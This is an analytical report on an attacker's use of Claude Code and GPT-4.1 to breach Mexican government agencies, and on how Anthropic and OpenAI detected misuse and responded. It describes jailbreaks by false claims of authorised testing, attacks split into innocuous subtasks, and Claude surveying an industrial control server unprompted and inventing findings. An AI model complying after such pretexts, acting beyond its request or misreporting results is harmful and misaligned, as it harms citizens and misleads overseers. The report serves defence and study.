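# How Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the use of their models in the Mexican government hack

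## The breach and the part each AI model played

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the networks of at least nine Mexican government bodies and copied hundreds of millions of records about citizens. The attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for much of the technical work. Gambit Security, an Israeli security start-up, found the attacker's files, including long conversations with Claude, and made the case public in the last week of February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they had banned the accounts involved.

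The attacker used Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It can write and run commands on a computer, so a user can give it a goal and let it do most of the typing. The attacker used GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025, through the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model without the chat website. Much of the press called this "ChatGPT", which blurs the difference between a person asking for advice and a program sending data in bulk.

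### Seven weeks in the Mexican networks

Gambit's fullest account is its technical report of 10 April 2026, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. The company had delayed it to give the affected bodies more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. SOCRadar, another security firm, summarised the findings in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) and dated the start of the preparations to November 2025, when the attacker set up the project before touching a live government system.

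The first recorded intrusion came on 27 December. Oasis Security found that date in activity logs during its own analysis of files from a server the attacker had used, described in *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026). The security company Trend Micro found the same starting date for what looks like the same campaign, which it tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040. It counted six Mexican government entities compromised by 4 January, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Target Latin American Governments and Financial Sectors* (2026).

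The attacker first breached the federal tax authority, known as SAT, and within a month had reached every institution on Gambit's list. The attacker got into the office network of Monterrey's water utility in January. Activity continued until mid-February.

Gambit's researchers were trying out new ways of watching what hackers do online when they found publicly available evidence of several recent attacks. The evidence of one attack included the Claude conversations. Bloomberg reported this on 25 February in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

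Those records are excellent evidence of what the attacker typed and how Claude replied. They are less direct evidence of the damage, because a success message in a log doesn't prove that a database was stolen. But Oasis also found stolen material on the server, including unencrypted database files, internal credentials, and birth, marriage and death records.

### What the attacker took

The table follows the list that SOCRadar drew from Gambit's technical report. Some entries describe stolen records, and others describe control over systems, a different kind of harm that is harder to count.

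| Body | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| SAT, the federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, login credentials for the whole network; access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, hundreds of judicial records, thousands of employee credentials |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records, millions of population registry entries |
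| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; 37 database servers, and hidden software across 20 state agencies |
| INE, the national electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records, with tens of millions more estimated to be within reach |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
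| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bid records |
| Tamaulipas state government | Control of the system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

Gambit Security (2026) advertised "195 million identities" in its press release of 25 February, but Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so these cannot be 195 million living Mexicans. Companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates presumably make up a good part of the total. The civil registry figure counts births, marriages and deaths, so one person can appear several times.

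The blog post in which Gambit first disclosed the breach, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), also contains a clear error. It lists "295 civil records", a figure that Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* repeated after the technical report had come out. A missing "million" would be the obvious explanation, but 295 million doesn't match the later figure of about 220 million either. The later figure is the better one to use because it comes from the longer analysis.

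Gambit and Oasis both put the volume of stolen data at about 150 gigabytes. That is an average of about 300 bytes, or a few lines of text, for each of the roughly 490 million records that the table counts individually. This size is plausible for rows copied from databases but far too small for scanned documents.

The attacker's motive is less clear. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the aim was to collect as many government identities as possible, and that the attacker had asked Claude where else such identities might be stored. Simpson took this as a sign that some of the targets were opportunistic. The attacker also built a service that pulled taxpayer data from SAT's live systems, and a program that used real taxpayer data to forge official tax certificates. These tools may have been meant for committing fraud or for sale to others who would, but in February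 Gambit did not know whether or how the attacker had used the stolen identities.

### How the work divided between the two models

The attacker used Claude Code for the hands-on part of the breach, sending it 1,088 prompts over 34 logged sessions, which led to 5,317 commands. Gambit attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines to Claude Code. Gambit also recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts and counted 20 programs written to exploit 20 different publicly catalogued flaws. Claude revised one script eight times in seven minutes.

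The 75% measures volume, not who was in charge. Gambit's press release says Claude worked "under the guidance of the attacker". A person picked the tax authority as the first target and supplied the false story about what the work was for. Still, five commands per prompt is a lot of delegation, and the attacker was evidently not requesting, reading and pasting in code one line at a time.

The attacker used GPT-4.1 for a narrower task, analyzing data from SAT's internal servers. The attacker's 17,550-line Python program collected technical data from 305 of these servers, sent it to OpenAI's API and got back 2,597 structured reports describing what each machine did and what it gave access to. According to Simpson, the reports amounted to ready-made plans, with the next targets and the credentials to use on them. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude.

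Bloomberg's February story gives a slightly different account, in which the attacker turned to ChatGPT for extra advice whenever Claude ran into trouble, including advice on how likely the victims were to notice. Both may well have happened, but the automated pipeline is better documented and accounts for far more of the output. OpenAI's statement that its tools had refused the attacker's prohibited requests is hard to reconcile with 2,597 finished reports.

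Gambit and SOCRadar differ on how much the models added. Gambit's press release describes one person directing AI "to operate as a nation-state-level team of operators and analysts". SOCRadar was more cautious, saying that the techniques were mostly familiar and that the change was in speed and scale. Many of the systems were outdated or unsupported and had known, unpatched flaws, so a competent human team could have got into them too. There is strong evidence that the models made the attacker faster, because the logs are timestamped, but less evidence that they made the attacker more skilled. The attacker did ask Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and kept using the answers, which suggests that the attacker lacked that knowledge beforehand.

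### Claude's refusals, and what came after them

Claude responded to the early requests with several warnings and refusals. The attacker had described the work as part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. When the instructions turned out to include wiping the traces of the work, Claude objected, according to a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". It added that real testers have to document what they do.

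Claude's answer correctly identified the problem with the request, but within about 40 minutes the attacker had got it to comply by falsely presenting the break-in as authorised security testing. Anthropic's representative called this a jailbreak, the term for getting a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, and said the attacker had kept trying until something worked.

Gambit and SOCRadar describe the 40 minutes slightly differently. Gambit said in its February blog post that it took 40 minutes to get past Claude's refusals. SOCRadar, working from the technical report, counts the 40 minutes from the first refusal until the attacker was running commands on a live government server. If SOCRadar is right, the 40 minutes include the first successful break-in, and Claude was refusing for only part of that time.

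A claim of authorised testing can work on a model because much security work is dual use, meaning that defenders and attackers do the same tasks. A tester hired by a company looks for weaknesses in its network, tries to exploit them, and sees how much access they give. An attacker does the same without the owner's permission. That permission is given outside the conversation, so although Claude asked about it, checking the answer was harder.

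Claude continued to refuse some requests after the first hour. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote in a passage quoted by Live Science that Claude resisted certain requests "throughout the campaign", questioning whether operations were legitimate, asking for evidence of authorisation, and declining to build particular tools. Anthropic's representative also said that Claude occasionally refused during the hacking. Oasis, which read logs from the attacker's server, found that Claude also refused at the beginning, citing its safety policies, but gave way as the attacker kept changing the scenario.

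Nobody disputes that Claude both refused and complied, but the proportion is unsettled. Sela gave no number for the later refusals, so it is impossible to tell whether they delayed the attacker by hours or only required rephrasing a sentence. The 5,317 executed commands suggest that the refusals were not much of an obstacle overall.

### The water utility in Monterrey

Gambit asked Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, to help analyse one of the break-ins, at the Monterrey area's municipal water and drainage utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its conclusions in *AI in the Breach*. The trade press reported them on 7 May, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

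Dragos found the same division of labour as Gambit. Claude did the main technical work, planning the intrusion and writing, testing and repairing the tools, while OpenAI's models processed the collected data and returned it as structured text in Spanish. Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered, so its analysis does not independently confirm Gambit's.

According to Dragos, the attacker gave Claude the broad task of gathering information across the utility's office network. Claude found a server linking that network to the equipment that monitors and controls the waterworks. It marked the server as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation, and ran automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had got into the industrial systems.

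*AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the page that presents Dragos's full report, stresses "what the AI did without being asked". This is partly fair, since the attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and had no real knowledge of it. But the attacker had asked Claude to survey a network it had no right to access, and part of the purpose of such a survey is to pick out the most interesting machine. Dragos also wrote that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that the scripts drew on publicly available techniques. It did find that AI saved time, reducing days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

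The files included a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, that the attacker used as their main toolkit once inside a network. It is about as long as the 17,550-line program that sent SAT's data to OpenAI. If they are the same program, or versions of it, Claude wrote the software through which the attacker used GPT-4.1.

The utility also suffered less damage than most of the victims. According to SOCRadar, better patching, better maintenance and stricter password handling kept the attacker from spreading further there. The attacker took procurement and bidding records, a much less serious loss than a whole country's tax files.

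### Where the accounts differ

Gambit has given inconsistent counts of the victims. The subheading of its press release gives nine government institutions, but the text gives ten government bodies and one financial institution. Its blog post gives the tax authority and "at least 8 other" organisations. Trade reporters used whichever count they had read; *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gives ten government bodies and the financial institution. Dragos later counted eleven government organisations plus the water utility. Nine is the most useful figure because it comes with names and a list of what the attacker took from each victim, but it is probably best read as a minimum.

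The number of attackers is also unsettled. Gambit referred to "an individual actor" in its press release, but to "a small group of individuals" in its blog post a day earlier. SOCRadar and VPNCentral read the April report as describing a single operator, though Live Science, citing the same report, still wrote of a group. Oasis also concluded that there was one attacker. Logs from one server can show one person's habits at the keyboard, but not whether anyone else was involved, so the disagreement was perhaps to be expected.

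No one has identified the attacker. Gambit's researchers said they did not believe a foreign government was behind the campaign. In June 2026, CloudSEK, an Indian security company, described a similar operation and attributed it, with medium confidence, to a hacking group called Mexican Mafia. It noted overlaps with the earlier breach, but also that nobody had attributed that breach to the group. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research arm of Palo Alto Networks, listed the infrastructure behind a related set of intrusions. The list includes the server address that Oasis had analysed, with a security certificate dated 27 February 2026, two days after Bloomberg's story. The same people may have continued their attacks, but server addresses change hands, so a shared address is not enough to identify them.

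Reports of how long the breach lasted differ mostly because they measure different periods. The February reports gave roughly a month, which fits Gambit's statement that the attacker reached all the institutions within a month of the first intrusion. The technical report covers all the activity, which ran for about seven weeks from late December to mid-February. Live Science's "two and a half months" is too long for the logged intrusions and is correct only if the count starts in early December or includes some of the preparation.

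Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story. On 25 February, the day after its blog post, it announced $61 million in funding from Spark Capital, Kleiner Perkins and Cyberstarts in a press release that gave the breach its own section. Gambit sells tools that help companies recover from attacks, and it concluded from the breach that prevention is no longer enough and that companies should invest in recovery. This is a reason to trust Gambit's counts more than its descriptions, but not a reason to think the logs are false. Oasis worked on files from the attacker's server and agreed with Gambit on the volume of data, the use of Claude and the initial refusals.

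### The denials in Mexico

Two of the bodies on the list dispute their inclusion. The electoral institute told Bloomberg that it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months and had strengthened its security. Jalisco's government denied being breached and said that only federal networks had been affected. SAT, the State of Mexico, Michoacán, Tamaulipas, the Mexico City civil registry and the water utility did not immediately respond. Mexico's national digital agency declined to discuss the breaches but said that cybersecurity was a priority.

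Mexican authorities had said briefly in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Bloomberg could not establish whether these were the same ones. Gambit wrote in its press release that the breach "was already known" and that only the attacker's method was news.

The two denials differ in kind. An institution that has "not identified" an intrusion may be telling the truth and still have had one. The evidence of a breach at SAT is strong. Gambit counted 305 SAT servers in the attacker's pipeline, and Oasis separately found files that appeared to come from a tax administration's internal systems. The evidence on Jalisco is less clear. Gambit's claims about it are among the most specific on the list, including the number of database servers, and they directly contradict the state government. But Oasis did not name Jalisco among the places connected with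 the files it had examined, which it listed as Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, along with federal agencies. It also did not name the electoral institute, although "federal agencies" might include it.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt a bare denial. CloudSEK reports that after the Oaxaca state government denied a breach of its police records in 2024, the hackers replaced the government's official website with their own image to prove the breach had happened. CloudSEK also notes that affected institutions have disputed some of the hackers' claims in such cases, especially about the size of the stolen databases. For Jalisco and the electoral institute, the public evidence still comes mainly from Gambit's reading of the attacker's files.

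## How Anthropic and OpenAI detected misuse before the breach

When the attacker began targeting the Mexican networks, both companies already had several layers of defence against people who use their models for hacking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published on 12 August, is the fuller public description. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), came out on 10 December, 17 days before the first recorded intrusion. Attackers read these posts too, so it is understandable that neither gives detection rates or typical delays. Without those figures, the posts are better evidence of what each layer was for than of how well it worked.

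### Six layers of defence

| Layer | What it covers | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The uses a customer agrees to avoid | Before any use, and later as grounds for a penalty | Nothing by itself |
| Refusal training | The current conversation, including any false story in it | While the model is answering | One answer or action |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers as they pass through | During the conversation | One answer; a flag can also lead to action against the account |
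| Later review | Stored conversations, or summaries of them, across a whole account | After the conversation | Further misuse, if staff act on the result |
| Threat intelligence team | Linked accounts, plus evidence from outside the company | After a lead or a search by an analyst | One actor's access through all the accounts the team can find |
| Account enforcement | The account's record of violations | After another layer has found something | All further use of that account |

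Shortly before the breach, Anthropic made its usage policy more explicit by adding a section against breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. The section took effect on 15 September 2025, and Anthropic (2025) attributed the change to new risks from agentic tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic builds its classifiers to detect specific violations of the policy, and staff need the policy as grounds for a ban. OpenAI also cites violations of its usage policies as the reason for the bans in its threat reports.

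Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with illegal harm and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. Before releasing a model, the company tests it on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Results could vary by product. According to the news story *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test but did worse in a test of Claude Code. That test included requests for malware and for code to knock websites offline. Anthropic had also tested malicious use of Claude Code separately for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it evidently regarded the coding agent as a distinct risk.

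OpenAI was training its models to refuse requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse" while staying as helpful as possible to defenders and students. Many dual-use requests fall outside that standard because they aren't clear abuse by themselves.

Anthropic's classifiers are specially instructed or trained versions of Claude that work alongside the model answering the user. Several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to write malware, for example, the system can add to Claude's instructions to steer its answer. In August 2025, Anthropic could stop Claude from answering altogether only "in a narrow set of cases."

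Anthropic partly explained why it was cautious. Its classifiers had to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, without using too much computing power or hindering harmless users. At that volume, even a very low error rate would produce many false alarms, and security professionals would presumably trigger a disproportionate share of them. OpenAI listed slightly different options for activity that appeared unsafe. It could block the answer, pass the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement. It disclosed less than Anthropic about how its detectors worked.

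Anthropic used a method it calls hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. The system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. A month of network scans against unrelated organisations, for example, is much more unusual than a single scan. Anthropic applied the method to potentially harmful cyber use and to Claude's ability to operate a computer. It also had a privacy-preserving tool called Clio that groups conversations by topic, mainly to measure how people use Claude.

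Anthropic's threat intelligence team looked for misuse that the automated systems missed. Its investigators compared account activity with typical use, checked outside reports against the company's own records, and watched hacker forums and messaging channels. OpenAI also had a threat intelligence programme, and its published cases show its methods more clearly than the December post does.

Account enforcement has the largest published numbers of any layer. Anthropic (2025) banned about 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. Users appealed 35,000 of those decisions, and Anthropic overturned about 1,000. The total isn't limited to hacking, so it doesn't measure how many attackers the company caught. At OpenAI, automated systems and human reviewers both handled enforcement, considering legal requirements, severity and repeated violations.

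A banned user can also open another account. Anthropic had defences against fraudulent sign-ups, but OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that some banned users keep trying. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in June 2025, describes a political commenting operation linked to a Philippine marketing company that apparently tried several times to return after its ban. An influence operation with likely links to Iran did return after OpenAI disrupted it in August 2024, and OpenAI banned it again.

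### How long the companies kept conversations

Anthropic's staff could review conversations only for as long as the company kept them. On consumer plans, which can include Claude Code, Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user had agreed to their use in training, and up to 30 days otherwise. For API customers, the normal limit was 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If a classifier flagged a conversation, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allowed it to use flagged conversations to train its detection systems.

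An early alert therefore mattered even if nobody acted on it immediately. Under a 30-day limit, an unflagged conversation from 27 December could have been deleted by 26 January, about three weeks before the Mexican campaign ended. Anthropic reserved the right to keep data longer to enforce its policy, but someone would first have had to suspect the account.

OpenAI also kept chats and API data for different periods. It kept ordinary ChatGPT users' chats until they deleted them, then removed them within 30 days. API requests and answers left its logs after 30 days whatever the customer did, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). An investigator could therefore look further back in ChatGPT chats that users hadn't deleted. OpenAI still monitored the API. According to a later version of the developer documentation, it creates abuse-monitoring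 logs for all API use by default. These logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results, and OpenAI can keep them longer if it needs to protect someone from harm.

OpenAI kept much more data for part of 2025 because a court hearing the newspaper's lawsuit had ordered it to preserve ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September, three months before the first intrusion. An extension would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI kept the preserved data under a legal hold and could use it only to meet legal obligations.

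Some business customers get stricter terms, under which the AI company stores little or none of their data. OpenAI never logged the prompts and answers of customers with "zero data retention". Anthropic's version can cover companies that use Claude Code through their own API key, but Anthropic still keeps the classifier results and makes an exception for combating misuse. These terms make misuse harder to detect. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, warns that abuse detection "may be less accurate" if a customer opts out of human review.

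The Mexican attacker probably did not have such an agreement, since both companies require approval for it. The ordinary 30-day limit is more relevant, at least for GPT-4.1, which the attacker used through the API.

### Anthropic's August 2025 cases

Four months before the Mexican breach, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a closely similar case. In about a month, a criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude Code helped to find vulnerable systems, collect logins and move through the victims' networks. It also analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

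This attacker, too, claimed to be doing authorised security testing, in a file of standing instructions sent with every request. Anthropic therefore knew by August that such a false claim could get Claude Code to take part in real break-ins.

Anthropic banned the accounts and gave its partners technical indicators, which are traces that other defenders can search for. It also began work on a classifier for this type of activity and on another detection method that would feed into its normal enforcement. In a shorter summary from the same month, Anthropic (2025) described the classifier as already developed, which goes further than the full report. The classifier was presumably in use four months later, although neither text says when it was deployed.

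Less reassuringly, Anthropic found this criminal through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that an analyst went looking without being alerted by a routine alarm. This detail appears only in passing, in the account of another attacker whom Anthropic found the same way. That attacker, apparently Chinese, used Claude over a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets and seems to have compromised large telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic responded by adding monitoring and new detection systems and notifying the authorities.

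Nine months is several times as long as the Mexican campaign. Anthropic didn't disclose when during that period it noticed the attacker, so it may have taken much less than nine months to do so. Still, the case was the clearest public warning before December that someone could use Claude in hacking operations for a long time.

The same report describes a case where automated detection worked almost perfectly. A North Korean group created four accounts in October 2024, and Anthropic's systems banned two of them immediately. The group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. But it had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already published. Anthropic's systems would have had no such records to match against an attacker with no known history.

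Clio, the topic-grouping tool, also led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Review after the fact can identify such a developer and prevent further misuse, but it would have to be extremely fast to prevent the first use of the malware.

In two other cases, Anthropic again banned the accounts and then improved its detection methods. After finding a British-based seller of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, it added ways to detect when users upload, modify or generate malware. It used public reporting and tips from partners to find North Korean workers who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, and afterwards improved its tools for matching such information with activity on its service.

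### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and made public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some at major technology companies and government agencies.

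The operators had built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instance working on it had no information about the wider purpose. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Refusal training works poorly against this combination because the evidence of harm is spread over many conversations and the explanation in each is plausible.

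People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen logins and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while people spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

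Anthropic based this estimate partly on the operation's speed. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. However, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic said very little about how it caught the group beyond stating that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that it detected the volume or persistence of the activity rather than any single request. It also looks like an improvement on the cases from August, in which an analyst had to search for the misuse. But an operation running at several requests per second is unusually conspicuous, and a detector that catches it might miss a slower one.

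Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Ten days is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, but accounts that Anthropic had not yet linked to the group could presumably have stayed active during that time.

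The delay before detection matters more, but Anthropic gave no start date for calculating it. By the time Anthropic noticed, the group had already broken into some of its targets, and evidence suggested that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning an account stops an attacker from using Claude but doesn't remove their access to networks they have already breached, so notifying victims was at least as important as the bans.

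### OpenAI's threat reports of 2025

OpenAI published threat reports in February, June and October 2025. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, described bans on accounts connected with influence operations and with an operation based in Cambodia. The June and October reports had more on hacking, with five cyber cases between them.

One of the June cases is good evidence that OpenAI could connect activity across accounts. A Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. No single account would have shown much of a pattern. OpenAI detected the activity through what it called its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but didn't explain how the process worked. It banned all the accounts and worked with the site that hosted the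 malware to have it removed. OpenAI believed it had caught the operation early, and saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

In the other June case, accounts shared infrastructure with two hacking groups that others had publicly linked to China. The accounts' users asked for help with scripts, system administration and research on American defence technology. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators with other companies. It concluded that the models gave the groups nothing they couldn't have found in public sources.

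OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the October report with the same title, put the number of networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024 at more than 40. Its three cyber cases involved different actors but similar requests:

- Russian-speaking users developed tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for separate pieces of code that they could probably combine elsewhere.
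- Korean-speaking users worked on malware and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up information. Each account kept to a narrow task, and the activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had described.
- Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing messages and debugged their tools. In at least one instance the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

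In all three cases OpenAI banned the accounts, and in at least the first two it shared indicators with partners.

Many of these requests fell into what OpenAI called a "gray zone", where the same prompt could come from an attacker or an ordinary programmer. OpenAI therefore looked for patterns in each actor's behavior instead of judging each exchange separately, much as Anthropic did with its summaries. OpenAI could also see less of what happened next than Anthropic could. In the Russian-speaking case, any attack using the code happened outside OpenAI's systems. Claude Code can run commands itself, so Anthropic's records can include much of the attack.

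OpenAI also reported that it increasingly found actors who appeared to be using several AI models, and it credited a report by Anthropic with helping it connect one influence operation to an actor it had already banned. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used in the espionage campaign. When an attacker divides the work between two companies' models, neither company can see the whole operation unless they share information while it is under way.

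All five of OpenAI's cyber cases concerned ChatGPT accounts. The reports give no example of the company catching a program that sent stolen data to its API in bulk, though it may still have been monitoring the API. OpenAI had already encountered the general idea behind the Mexican attacker's use of GPT-4.1. One of the China-linked users in the June report had researched how to have a model analyse network scans automatically and propose the next commands, and OpenAI also found users in that China-linked network generating testing scripts for its API.

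OpenAI has repeatedly found that its models gave attackers no new capabilities, which is plausible for these cases. That finding is less informative about whether the models helped attackers work faster, which is the advantage best supported by the evidence from Mexico.

### What the companies said they could detect in December 2025

Anthropic made its most recent claims in its November report on the espionage campaign. It said it had expanded detection to cover new attack patterns and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Its systems for detecting autonomous attacks early were still prototypes, and it was still developing techniques for investigating large operations spread over many accounts. Together with the summaries of account activity and the work on a classifier from August, this amounted to a claim that Anthropic could recognise attacks like those it had already seen, but was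 still working on catching them early. Anthropic introduced probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, only in 2026.

In its post of 10 December, OpenAI said that it watched for signs of hacking throughout the products that ran on its "frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones. It is unclear whether this covered GPT-4.1, because that model dated from April 2025 and OpenAI had since released much more capable ones. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The post was mainly about preparing for future models that might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. An attacker would not need a model that capable to sort through server data.

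Neither company had said how quickly it expected to catch an attacker. OpenAI said in the same post that no system could be guaranteed to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

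## Account bans and public statements, February to May 2026

In the Mexican case, both companies apparently acted on a tip. Anthropic's representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, and OpenAI wrote that it valued Gambit's "outreach", according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026). Anthropic had used its own searches and alarms to find the two most similar attackers, the extortionist it described in August 2025 and the espionage group of that September.

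Anthropic and OpenAI probably had less than two weeks with Gambit's full evidence before Bloomberg published their replies. The attacker's files record activity up to mid-February, so Gambit could not have had the full set before then. Dragos puts the recovery in late February, which would leave Gambit only a few days to read more than a thousand prompts, contact both companies and brief a reporter before publishing its first blog post on 24 February. That is a tight schedule, and Dragos may have been using the date loosely.

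| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Known response from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Gambit's first blog post | None |
| 25 February | Gambit's press release and Bloomberg's story | Both companies say they have banned accounts |
| March | Follow-up coverage, much of it based on Bloomberg | Nothing new |
| 10 April | Gambit's technical report, with figures for both models | Nothing new |
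| 6 May | Dragos's report on the Monterrey water utility | OpenAI gives a second statement |
| 10 September | Anthropic's threat report on December 2025 to August 2026 | No Mexican government case in the section on hacking |

### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic answered Bloomberg through an unnamed representative, and Bloomberg paraphrased almost everything, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic said. Knobloch, in *Claude*, an article for the German technology site heise, wrote that Anthropic "is investigating" the incident, whereas Bloomberg reported that the investigation had already taken place. Bloomberg's version is more reliable because Knobloch was retelling its story. If Anthropic had finished by 25 February, it worked quickly, since it had needed ten days to establish the extent of the espionage campaign. Anthropic hasn't published its findings.

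The representative also said that Anthropic had disrupted the activity. There may have been little left to disrupt, because the latest published end date for the hacking, mid-February, is before the date Dragos gives for the discovery.

"Disrupted" may mean only that Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uses the same word for every case, including those in which the attackers had already stolen their victims' data and put it online. The word may instead mean that Anthropic noticed the attacker by itself and acted while the campaign was still going on. The first explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic would have had every reason to mention it if it had done this, but its statement is compatible with both.

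Nobody disputes that Anthropic banned accounts. Bloomberg reported that it banned "the accounts involved", which Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* (2026) strengthened to "all of the accounts involved". Anthropic could ban only the accounts it had linked to the attacker, and it is unclear how many the attacker used. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* described the attacker's access to Claude as a commercial subscription, in the singular. But according to VPNCentral's later summary, Gambit told the security news site Dark Reading in March that it suspected a small group, probably of fewer than five people. A group could easily have had more than one account.

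The representative also said that Anthropic feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude so that it can learn from them. This describes a general practice, and Bloomberg did not report that the Mexican conversations were among the examples. The statement could mean that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse similar requests, which would make the next jailbreak harder. It could also mean that Anthropic trains its classifiers, which are themselves versions of Claude, to recognise such requests, which would make the next jailbreak easier to notice.

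The representative then said that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's latest models at the time, had probes that could disrupt misuse by future attackers. In its account of the statement, Bloomberg didn't report which model the hacker had used or whether the probes would have reacted to the hacker's requests. VentureBeat objected that the improvements had come too late for the Mexican taxpayers whose records unknown people already had.

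Anthropic conceded the main point, that the attacker had jailbroken Claude through repeated attempts. Gambit gave a slightly different account of the decisive moment. It said the attacker gave up arguing with Claude and switched to a better-prepared approach, which makes it sound as if one good attempt was enough.

*Vibe Hacking*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, partly supports both accounts. Trend Micro found a server on which the attacker had left conversations exposed. It used technical traces from Gambit's fuller report to confirm that both firms were describing the same group, which had previously seemed only likely. Trend Micro found that Claude frequently refused the attacker's requests but gave way after repeated attempts, which could well include the change of approach that Gambit described. Trend Micro may have read some of the same files as Gambit, though, so its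 findings are more useful as a check on Gambit's interpretation than as separate evidence.

### OpenAI's claim of refusal

OpenAI told Bloomberg by email that it had found the hacker trying to use its models in ways its policies prohibit. It said that its tools had refused to comply and that it had banned the accounts.

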